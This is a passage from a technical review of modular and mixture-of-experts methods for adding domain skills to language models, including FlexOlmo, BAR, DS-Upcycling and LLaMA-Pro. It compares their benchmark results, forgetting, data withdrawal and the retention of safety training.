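The number of experts may explain the difference. Three domain experts form three pairs that were never trained together, while seven form 21. The router therefore has more chances to choose badly, and some of the added experts are poor at these tests. A separate Reddit specialist, for example, scored only 36.5. The combined model retained less general ability, but that ability was still recoverable because the public expert was unchanged throughout.

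In the full model, tuning raised the average over all tests from 51.3 to 52.4 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5.

### What FlexOlmo kept and learned

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained ordinary dense specialists on each domain set, letting every weight change. The table shows results from the version with four sets, including the public one. The nine general tests are multiple-choice and cover everyday reasoning, science and reading.

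| Model | Nine general tests | Five written-answer tests | Mathematics | Code | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 68.4 | 58.8 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 63.8 | 46.3 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 38.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Educational text specialist | 63.0 | 52.8 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Equal average of all weights | 70.6 | 53.8 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
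| Branch-Train-Merge | 69.0 | 58.5 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, public data only | 69.6 | 57.9 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | 71.0 | 59.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |

The code specialist lost much of its general ability. Its score fell from 68.4 to 38.7 on the nine general tests and from 57.0 to 30.0 on MMLU, only five points above random guessing. FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than the public model on the general tests, matched the mathematics specialist and kept about three quarters of the code specialist's gain.

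Averaging the weights of the public model and the three specialists gave 70.6 on the nine general tests, almost the same as FlexOlmo's 71.0, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than the public one. FlexOlmo's recovery on these tests therefore doesn't by itself show that its design is better. But the averaged model lost much of the specialists' skill in mathematics and code. FlexOlmo's main advantage is that it kept both general ability and mathematical skill.

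Shi and colleagues put Branch-Train-MiX at a disadvantage by using only public data for its final training. This restriction fits a setting where nobody can pool private text, but it removes a central part of the original method. The low average of 40.0 is therefore weak evidence of how well Branch-Train-MiX works when data can be shared.

With all seven domain sets and the public set, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the public model. On the nine general tests, FlexOlmo scored 70.8, the public model scored 68.7, and none of the seven specialists scored above 64.7. Combining experts therefore helped even where no specialist was better than the public model.

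### The cost of keeping the data apart

Shi and colleagues estimated this disadvantage by training ordinary mixtures of experts on all four sets together. One used the same compute as FlexOlmo, so it trained on only half as much data, and averaged 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo's 47.8. Another trained on the same amount of data as FlexOlmo with twice the compute, and averaged 51.5.

FlexOlmo therefore looks competitive when compute is limited, but pooling the data still gives better results when the developer has enough compute for the extra training. The gap was widest on code, where the larger run scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo 17.3. The comparison used only four sets, so it doesn't show how the gap changes as the number of owners grows.

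### What the 41% gain refers to

The FlexOlmo abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41%, as does the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The text describes this figure as the gain over the public model across 31 tests. But the reported averages give a gain of about 24% with eight sets (from 42.4 to 52.4) and 30% with four (from 36.9 to 47.8).

Averaging the percentage gains for the eleven groups of tests doesn't give 41% either. The result is about 189%, mainly because the code score rises from 1.1 to 17.2. The conference's listing for *FlexOLMo* attributes the 41% to the restricted data but doesn't give the calculation.

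The abstract's other main figure, a 10.1% improvement over earlier merging methods, does match the reported averages of 52.4 for FlexOlmo and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. The same calculation gives a 24% improvement over the public model.

### Withdrawing an owner's data

To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert from every block, along with its rows in the router. This removes every weight trained on the private text, because the shared layers, unlike those in DEMix, were never trained on it. Deleting all seven domain experts leaves the public expert and the frozen shared layers, which together are the original public model.

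Router tuning complicates the guarantee slightly. The developer tunes all the router's rows together on public documents that each owner selected with a classifier trained on private text. If one owner leaves, the remaining rows may still reflect that owner's selection. The developer could avoid this by restoring the untuned rows, or by tuning again without the documents that owner selected.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores on news writing fell and scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. This shows that the other experts can work without it, but it is a weak test of whether the private information has gone. A language model judged the news writing for quality, and a model can write a good news story without remembering any particular article. The public model already scored 76.0, compared with 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo.

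Deleting an expert also doesn't remove copies of the same information from the public data. Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to separate news and creative writing from a general web collection, and any articles it missed would have stayed in the public set. The guarantee covers the influence of an owner's training set, but not information about its contents that the model learned from other data.

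### Can someone extract the private text?

An owner who shares an expert keeps the documents private but releases weights trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested whether the text can be extracted from those weights. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other.

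The rate was 0.1% (about 10 documents) for the public model, which had not trained on the mathematics set, 1.6% (about 160) for the dense mathematics specialist and 0.7% (about 70) for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. To check the method, the researchers overtrained a model for 100 epochs, and the same attack extracted 60% of its documents.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the mathematics results are probably an upper bound, because they describe the mathematics set as the smallest and the expert saw it about three times. But their figures list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit text. Training on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes through the Reddit set, so its extraction rate could be higher.

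Even 0.7% could be unacceptable for medical records. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights. They did not test how much this would reduce an expert's performance.

### The cost of running the joined model

The full FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and runs four of its eight experts for each token. It therefore uses about 20 billion weights per token, nearly three times as many as the public model. These totals imply that each expert has about 4.25 billion weights and the shared parts have about 3 billion. Adding a domain therefore increases storage by about 4.25 billion weights, but doesn't increase the computation per token if four experts are still active.

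MMLU scores rose as FlexOlmo ran more experts, up to four, and then levelled off. Running more experts also makes the comparison with the public model less fair, since some of FlexOlmo's gain may come from using more weights per token.

Smaller experts would need less storage. *FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the design so that low-rank experts, which work much like LoRA adapters, can run alongside full-size ones under the same router.

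Another limit is that FlexOlmo's experts were trained only to predict the next token in documents. Freezing the attention layers worked for that training. However, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), which uses Branch-Train-MiX as a baseline, found that freezing all the shared layers fails in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and use tools.

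## BAR: separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety

A developer who adds a new skill to a chat model wants it to keep following instructions and refusing harmful requests. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), Jacob Morrison, Sanjay Adhikesaven and colleagues extend a finished seven-billion-weight chat model. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), gives each new skill its own expert and its own sequence of training stages.

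The chat model comes from Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers had already put it through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning on conversations and instructions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded precise instruction following. The researchers add experts to this model for mathematics, code, tool use (writing structured calls to outside software) and safety (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones).

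### How BAR trains and joins its experts

For each domain, the researchers build a model with two feedforward experts in every block. One, called the anchor, is a frozen copy of the chat model's feedforward layer. The other is trainable and starts from the pretrained model's feedforward layer, so that it doesn't begin with behaviour learned in chat training.

The two experts share their attention layers, table of token vectors and output layer. BAR unfreezes more of these parts at each stage.

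| Stage | Training material | Shared parts that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Up to 50 billion tokens of domain text | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Two passes through domain and general instructions | Token table and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with answers that a program can check | All |

The mathematics and code experts go through all three stages. The tool-use and safety experts have only supervised fine-tuning.

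BAR then combines the anchor and the four domain experts into one model. The four domain models have different shared layers, so BAR averages those layers, as Branch-Train-MiX does. Training changed the attention layers only in the mathematics and code models, and averaging shrinks each change to a quarter of its size, but this does little visible harm. The mathematics score is 55.8 for the separate expert and 56.2 for the combined model, while the code score is 50.4 for the separate expert and 49.9 for the combined model. One likely reason is that the attention layers change little, since the learning rate for reinforcement learning is 1,500 times lower than the one for mid-training.

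Last, the researchers freeze everything except a new router, which they train on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain. This step is small, but it requires some data from every domain in one place, which FlexOlmo was designed to avoid.

As with Branch-Train-MiX, the averaging means a developer needs a saved copy to restore the original chat model, even though the anchor is intact.

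### Why the shared layers have to change

Morrison and colleagues first tried FlexOlmo's recipe of freezing all the shared layers, and it failed. Tool use depends on new special tokens that mark the start and end of a function call. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the token table and output layer frozen, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. A score near 20 seems to be the floor on this test, because a merged model that could do almost nothing else scored 19.7. In mathematics, freezing the shared layers left the reward flat throughout reinforcement learning.

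The researchers suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feedforward layers can hold, while later stages change broader behaviour, including what the model attends to. This fits the mathematics result better than the tool-use result, which has a narrower explanation, since a model can't learn a new token whose vector is frozen. The location of the trainable weights may matter more than their number. A shortage of them is an unlikely cause, because Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters spread over all the layers were enough for reinforcement learning.

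### General data protects what the frozen expert does not

To test whether a frozen copy of the original feedforward layers is enough to preserve the chat model's abilities, the researchers fine-tuned each expert twice, once on domain instructions alone and once on a mixture that included the general instructions used to train the chat model. The original model scores 48.9 on chat and 28.5 on knowledge.

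| Expert | Own domain, domain data only | Own domain, mixed data | Chat, domain data only | Chat, mixed data | Knowledge, domain data only | Knowledge, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 | 18.6 | 28.5 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 28.7 |

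With mathematics data alone, the chat score fell by about two thirds, even though the original expert was frozen and present in every block. IFEval, one of the two chat tests, uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. The IFEval score fell from 77.8 to 30.1, but only to 70.6 with general data in the mixture.

The anchor can't prevent this because the model's output also depends on the new expert and the shared parts. The mathematics data lacks examples that would train the new expert to produce suitable outputs in ordinary conversation, so general data supplies them.

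Mixing in general data lowered scores by 0.7 points on code and 2.3 on safety, but it improved the mathematics expert. That gain came entirely from GSM8K's school word problems, where the score rose from 46.0 to 62.7. The score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, stayed at 21.

Much of BAR's retention therefore comes from its training data. The researchers don't report results for an ordinary model trained on the same mixture for a single domain, so we can't tell how much the frozen expert adds.

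### How BAR compares with retraining and merging

Morrison and colleagues ran 19 tests in seven categories and averaged the category scores. The single tool-use test therefore counts as much as the five safety tests together.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
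| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Continued post-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 29.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 30.6 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 27.0 | 31.8 |
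| Weight merging, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Weight merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

Continued post-training trains the finished chat model on the new domains in turn. Retraining starts from an earlier checkpoint and trains one ordinary model on all the domains together.

BAR scored 1.3 points higher than a model retrained without mid-training, but this lead may not come only from using separate experts, because BAR's mathematics and code experts did have mid-training. A retrained model that also had mid-training beat BAR by 1.4 points, mostly because it scored nearly ten points higher on code. BAR also does far more computation per token, since all five of its experts run. If they are the same size as FlexOlmo's, BAR uses about 24 billion weights per token, compared with seven billion for the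 retrained models.

Branch-Train-MiX used the same domain data and stages as BAR but trained each specialist as a complete, separate model. The result was better than BAR at mathematics but much worse at code. The method may have been at a disadvantage, because only the router seems to have been trained after the merge in this comparison, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues' original version trains the whole merged model on a mixture of domains.

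Averaging whole models after mid-training destroyed nearly every ability. Morrison and colleagues think this happened because the models' weights had moved too far apart. A common measure of this is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models' weights, minus the average of the two models' losses. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that the barrier between LoRA experts rises as they train but stays below 0.35 even when they train far too long, apparently because the low rank keeps them close to the pretrained model, a constraint that full mid-training lacks.

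### Do new experts leave the earlier ones intact?

According to the abstract, developers can update experts with "no degradation to existing domains". To test this, the researchers added the experts one at a time and retrained the router after each addition.

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | MATH only | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
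| Mathematics added | 43.4 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code added | 38.5 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 40.6 | 56.5 | 32.4 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety added | 38.7 | 56.2 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

The added domains mostly kept their scores as the model grew. The mathematics average fell by 1.7 points when three more experts were added, and code and tool use barely changed. But the two tests in the mathematics average moved in opposite directions. GSM8K rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while MATH, which has harder problems, fell by about a fifth, from 40.0 to 31.6.

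Some of these differences are noise. The paper gives two sets of scores for what appears to be the same five-expert model, and they differ by as much as 4.8 points on one code test. In the second set, the MATH score is 33.4, still a fall of 6.6 points.

BAR did not preserve the original model's own skill, chat. The average chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.8 to 66.0. AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, fell from 20.0 to 11.4. Retraining also reduced the chat score, but only by 5.0 points without mid-training and 5.7 with it. BAR may have lost more because its experts start from weights that predate the chat model's reinforcement learning on precise instructions.

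The safety average also masks a decline on one of its five tests, which measures how often the model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. BAR scored 98.8 before it had a safety expert and 88.0 afterwards, so it now refuses about one in eight of these requests.

### Replacing one expert

A developer can also swap an expert for a better one. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, and left the other experts unchanged. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and scores in every other category changed by no more than two points. Nearly all the improvement came from the newer data. Tested alone, the old expert scored 29.7 on code, and the new one scored 49.3 before reinforcement learning and 50.4 after it.

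Adding reinforcement learning to a mathematics expert trained only with supervised fine-tuning raised the joined model's mathematics score by 13.0 points, from 43.2 to 56.2. Scores in the other categories changed by at most 1.1 points.

These swaps are the best evidence for BAR's main practical claim. The other experts' feedforward layers stay the same, but a new expert comes with its own version of the shared layers, which changes the average that all the experts use. The results suggest that this effect is small for one replacement, but the researchers didn't test a long series of replacements.

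### What happens when fewer experts run

BAR needs at least four of its five experts on every token, so the experts do not each handle only their own domain. If they did, a mathematics question would need little more than the mathematics expert and perhaps the anchor.

| Active experts | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
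| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |

With three active experts, the model is worse at mathematics than the original chat model, which scored 23.6. The router evidently fails to select the mathematics expert unless it can include nearly all the experts. Branch-Train-MiX shows a similar drop in mathematics, from 59.0 with four experts to 31.7 with three. BAR degrades less than Branch-Train-MiX with four experts active, but going from five to three lowers BAR's overall score by 12.3 points and Branch-Train-MiX's by 7.0. The researchers' claim that BAR degrades more gracefully is therefore true only with four.

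They suggest splitting each expert into smaller ones so that the router can choose among them more precisely. Wang and colleagues trained EMO as a mixture of experts from the start, and it keeps nearly its full performance on a given task with 12.5% of its experts. EMO's router learned to work with small groups of experts throughout pretraining, whereas BAR's router trains only briefly, after the experts have been trained.

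### Does isolation protect safety training?

An ordinary pipeline trains one model in stages, with supervised fine-tuning for every domain first and reinforcement learning last. Safety has no reinforcement learning stage here because Morrison and colleagues have no refusal data that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code therefore comes after the safety training, and they argue that it erodes what the model learned about refusing. In BAR, the safety expert gets no further training after its own fine-tuning. This protects it only partly, because reinforcement learning changes the attention layers it shares with the other experts.

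Their baselines only weakly support this argument. BAR scores 94.0 on safety, compared with 92.8 and 90.4 for the two retrained models. These gaps are small, and without scores from before reinforcement learning, it is impossible to tell whether or when the retrained models lost safety performance. The 1.2-point gap may also reflect BAR's greater readiness to refuse. Compared with the model retrained without mid-training, BAR averages about four points higher on the four other safety tests but 10.8 points lower on the harmless requests.

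In BAR, reinforcement learning did not consistently lower safety scores. It raised the mathematics expert's score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code expert's from 77.3 to 75.3.

The original chat model is a better example for the argument. The mathematics, code and tool-use experts had no dedicated safety data, yet they scored between 72.7 and 79.1 on safety after fine-tuning with the chat model's general instructions. The chat model learned from the same instructions, then went through reinforcement learning on instruction following, and scored only 51.3. The reinforcement learning may have reduced its safety, but the researchers don't report its score before that stage.

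Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning on checkable problems might leave safety alone. They divide the possible answers to a prompt x into types r. The ideal result of training is

p_new(r|x) = p_old(r|x) exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where g(r) is the chance that an answer of type r earns the reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe. If training doubles the weight of safe and unsafe types alike, 90% are still safe. If it doubles the safe ones and quadruples the unsafe ones, the share falls to 82%. Safety should therefore hold as long as being correct has nothing to do with being unsafe. But the formula treats each prompt separately. It leaves out the way training on mathematics problems changes weights that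 the model also uses for harmful requests, which is how forgetting normally happens.

Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but rose by 24.8 points in two models that had supervised fine-tuning on worked mathematical reasoning. The share still rose in several models after reinforcement learning. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for a chat model with 32 billion weights after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

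Evidence from Olmo 3, the source of much of BAR's fine-tuning data, points to a different stage: preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers. In the ordinary chat version, the rate on one set of harmful prompts was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of training, so later training did undo some of the safety. The rate rose during preference tuning, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on a second set of prompts.

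Whether late reinforcement learning damages earlier skills seems to depend on what it rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained single models with reinforcement learning on one domain after another. In their main model with eight billion weights, the mathematics and code stages each changed the chat scores by less than 2.5 points. An earlier stage that rewarded answers people prefer cut the IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1, because those answers often broke the exact instructions. A later stage on instruction following raised the score to 90.4.

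Very narrow training can reduce general ability much more. *CFA* (2026) reports that a small model for images and text, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 99.8% accuracy on questions about medical books, but its score on the worst-affected general test fell by 67.4%.

These studies suggest that mathematics and code are among the safer subjects for late reinforcement learning. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning shifts a model's outputs relatively little. Isolating experts may be more useful against preference tuning and further supervised fine-tuning. Ai2's *BAR* model card lists released versions of the mathematics and code experts from before and after reinforcement learning, so other researchers can test those. It doesn't list the retrained baselines, which the argument is about.

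### What BAR saves and what it costs

BAR saves the most training when domains are added one at a time. A developer who retrains the whole model for each new domain processes one domain's data, then two, then three. For n domains, the total is n(n + 1)/2 domains' worth of data, which is 10 for four domains and 55 for ten. BAR trains only the new expert each time, so the totals are 4 and 10, plus a short run for the router. If all four domains are ready at the start, retraining the whole model once also processes four domains' data, so this advantage disappears.

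Each BAR expert takes more compute to train than an ordinary model on the same data, because the anchor runs beside it. Every expert also needs its own pass through the general instructions. But the developer doesn't have to search for a data mixture that suits all the domains at once, a search that can take many trial runs.

The joined model grows with every domain added, though smaller experts could reduce this growth. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that FlexMoRE, the variant of FlexOlmo with low-rank experts, did better than full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than knowledge tasks, so BAR's mathematics and code experts might be harder to shrink.

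Another option is to train specialists separately and then teach their skills to one ordinary model. Lambert's course notes on post-training, *Q&A 3*, describe this as the emerging practice in industry. The single model generates its own answers and is trained on the specialists' feedback about how to improve them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses such a stage to recover scores that fell during earlier specialised training. The finished model is no larger than before, but it has no separate code expert that a developer could later replace. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) keeps the specialists separate by compressing each one into 256 vectors placed before the user's prompt. Combining several of these sets of vectors helped some domains more than others.

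BAR's savings last only while the developer keeps the same underlying model. BAR trains each expert to work with one particular anchor, so a developer who moves to a newer chat model has to retrain all of them.

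## Adding law and medicine experts to an existing model

BAR relies on general instruction data, but a developer may have only a finished model and a collection of examples from each field. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2026) covers this case and compares most of the methods described so far on the same data.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B on 393,000 legal and 393,000 medical examples. The legal examples come from *LawInstruct*, which Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assembled from 58 annotated datasets. The medical examples come from MedINST, a similar collection. Cao and colleagues' own method, domain-specialised upcycling (DS-Upcycling), gives each field a full-sized feedforward expert.

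### Copying the feedforward layer

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) introduced upcycling in *Sparse Upcycling* as a way to get a stronger general model with less compute than training one from scratch. They continued training on general data and were not trying to solve forgetting.

Cao and colleagues convert every second block. In each one, the original feedforward layer f stays in place as the general expert, and two copies of it become the legal and medical experts. A router selects two of the three for each token and rescales their weights to sum to one. Because the experts start out identical, the choice of experts makes no difference at first:

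w₁ f(x) + w₂ f(x) = (w₁ + w₂) f(x) = f(x)

If the original layer outputs 8 and two copies of it are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the new layer outputs 5.6 + 2.4 = 8. The output stays the same only if the weights sum to 1, so the router must rescale them after discarding an expert. Suppose it gives three experts weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 and discards the smallest without rescaling the others. The layer then outputs 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, and the model gets worse before any further training. Komatsuzaki and colleagues describe this initial drop as a central difficulty of upcycling. Rescaling helped their image models but hurt their language models, so starting from the exact original output does not guarantee the best result after further training.

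### Training the router first

Before training any experts, Cao and colleagues take 256 examples each of legal, medical and general text. They run these through the original model and record the vectors that enter each feedforward layer they plan to convert. They then train each layer's router on those vectors alone, with a loss that depends on the example's label:

L = −log p_general, for general text

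L = −log(1 − p_irrelevant), for legal or medical text

Here p_general is the weight on the general expert, and p_irrelevant is the weight on the expert for the wrong field. For a legal token, if the router puts a weight of 0.7 on the general expert and 0.3 on the medical expert, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it selects the general and legal experts, the loss is zero however it divides the weight between them. This stage teaches the router to avoid using the medical expert on legal text, but not how much weight to give the legal expert. The router learns that later, during fine-tuning.

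The identical copies also help here, because the converted model initially produces the same vectors as the original, so each router at first receives the kind of input it was trained on. The routers are also small. In Llama, each has 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 weights, which helps explain why a few hundred examples are enough.

### Updating one expert at a time

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on law and medicine in turn, updating only the routers and the expert for the field being trained. The attention layers and the general expert stay frozen, so deleting the new experts and routers restores the original model exactly.

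The model is less certain to keep its general ability. The router always runs two experts, so a general token also passes through the legal or medical expert, whose output gets the weight not given to the general expert. Training the router pushes that weight towards zero but can't make it exactly zero.

### What each method kept and learned

The general score averages ten tests of reasoning, reading and everyday knowledge. The medical score averages four question sets, and the legal score averages three. "LoRA" here means one adapter per field, with both applied to every input at equal weight. LoRAMoE uses a gate to blend its adapters, and LLaMA-Pro adds whole transformer blocks.

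| Method | Llama, general | Llama, medicine | Llama, law | Qwen, general | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.8 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 66.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 65.0 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| LoRA | 66.3 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| LoRAMoE | 67.9 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 66.9 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
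| Ordinary upcycling, copied experts | 52.8 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 68.6 |
| DS-Upcycling | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 72.2 |

Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's general ability by 16 points and Qwen's by only 3. It also lowered Llama's medical score by more than 15 points, although half of the training examples were medical. Llama's legal average fell too, even though its score on CaseHOLD, which asks what legal rule a cited case stands for, rose from 52.3 to 76.1. Its score on the law subjects in MMLU fell from 68.0 to 46.0. The model had learned one legal task well but lost much of its broader legal knowledge, or at least its ability to use that knowledge in exam questions.

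Ordinary upcycling starts with a random router and trains the whole model on the domain data. It did about as badly as full fine-tuning, because it also lets every weight change. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of setting the new experts' starting values, from exact copies to random numbers, and Llama's general score ended between 51.9 and 52.8 each time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' upcycled Llama-2 did keep its general ability, but their training data included general text.

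With plain LoRA, the model kept most of its general ability but performed worse because both adapters ran on every input. Qwen's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.5 to 50.6.

DS-Upcycling had the highest average in all six columns and beat the base model on every legal and medical test. CaseHOLD accounted for most of its legal gain, 89% on Llama and 84% on Qwen. Gains on the other two legal tests were between 0.8 and 2.0 points. The medical training data came from the same family of question sets as the medical tests, so the medical scores partly measure practice on familiar kinds of question.

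### Adding whole blocks instead of experts

*LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) makes a model deeper instead of wider. It inserts a copied block after every fourth block of Llama-2-7B, increasing the total from 32 blocks to 40. It sets the final matrices of each copy's attention and feedforward layers to zero, so the new block initially passes its input through unchanged. Training then updates only the new blocks.

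Training on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics raised the HumanEval score from 13.1 to 28.7. The average over five general tests was 58.6, compared with 58.3 for the original model. CodeLlama, a version of Llama-2 that Meta trained on 500 billion tokens with no weights frozen, scored 33.5 on HumanEval but only 46.7 on the general tests.

Wu and colleagues also trained on American court documents and tested whether the model could spot unfair clauses in online terms of service.

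| Method | Five general tests | MMLU only | Unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.3 | 46.9 | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 41.1 | 70.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 65.3 |
| Two experts per block | 56.6 | 42.5 | 67.3 |
| Eight added blocks | 56.7 | 41.7 | 75.1 |

The added blocks learned the legal task best. Wu and colleagues write that all the expanded models preserve general ability, but MMLU fell by five points with eight added blocks, almost as much as with full fine-tuning. Every token has to pass through the new blocks because there is no router to send general text around them.

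Cao and colleagues used a much larger expansion. To match the number of trainable weights across methods, they divided each model into four groups of layers and inserted seven new layers in each, for a total of 28. This may have hurt the method. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried LLaMA-Pro on a small Qwen model in *MoE-LPR*, 12 added layers worked best, while 24 caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' test, Llama with 28 extra layers learned almost no law, but that is weak evidence of how eight well-spaced blocks would have done.

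### What the averages hide

LoRAMoE raised Qwen's general average from 68.0 to 69.3, but performance did not hold up on every test. The score on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 75.0 to 65.0, or about 28 fewer correct answers out of 277. Gains on other tests offset this drop in the average, especially a rise from 52.7 to 62.7 on ARC-Challenge's school science questions.

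Legal and medical training is unlikely to have taught Qwen that much school science. Both base models had only been pretrained, so practice at answering questions probably helped them use what they had already learned. Such gains can offset real losses in an average, so Harmon and colleagues count lost and gained answers separately.

RTE also accounts for nearly all of DS-Upcycling's lead over LoRAMoE in general ability. On the other nine tests, DS-Upcycling, LoRAMoE and plain LoRA all average 69.8 with Qwen. With Llama, DS-Upcycling averages 68.3 and LoRAMoE 68.2. The evidence that full-sized experts protect general ability better than adapters therefore comes from one small test. DS-Upcycling's lead over LoRAMoE in law and medicine, between 1.6 and 2.9 points, is more substantial.

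Cao and colleagues mark many of their leads as statistically significant over three random seeds. On most tests, however, scores vary between seeds about as much for the untrained base models as for the trained models. Cao and colleagues therefore probably repeated only the testing with each seed, not the training. If so, the significance tests do not measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

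### Router supervision and restricted updates

Cao and colleagues removed the two parts of the method one at a time to measure the effect of each. One version starts with a random router. The other trains the router first but updates both new experts while training on each field.

| Version | Llama, general | Llama, medicine | Llama, law | Qwen, general | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
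| Complete method | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Random router at the start | 67.9 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 69.8 |
| Both new experts updated | 64.3 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Restricting the updates mattered most on Llama, where updating both experts lowered the general-ability score by 4.5 points and the medical score by 6.1. It also raised the score on CaseHOLD, a legal task, from 75.5 to 83.2, but learning that task better apparently made the model worse at medicine.

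Training the router first mainly helped with law, adding 2.4 points on Llama and 2.3 on Qwen. It wasn't needed to maintain the general average, since the versions with a randomly initialised router also scored at least as high as the base models. On Llama, the apparent benefit of router training for general ability again comes entirely from RTE, as the version with a randomly initialised router scored slightly higher on the other nine tests (68.7 compared with 68.3).

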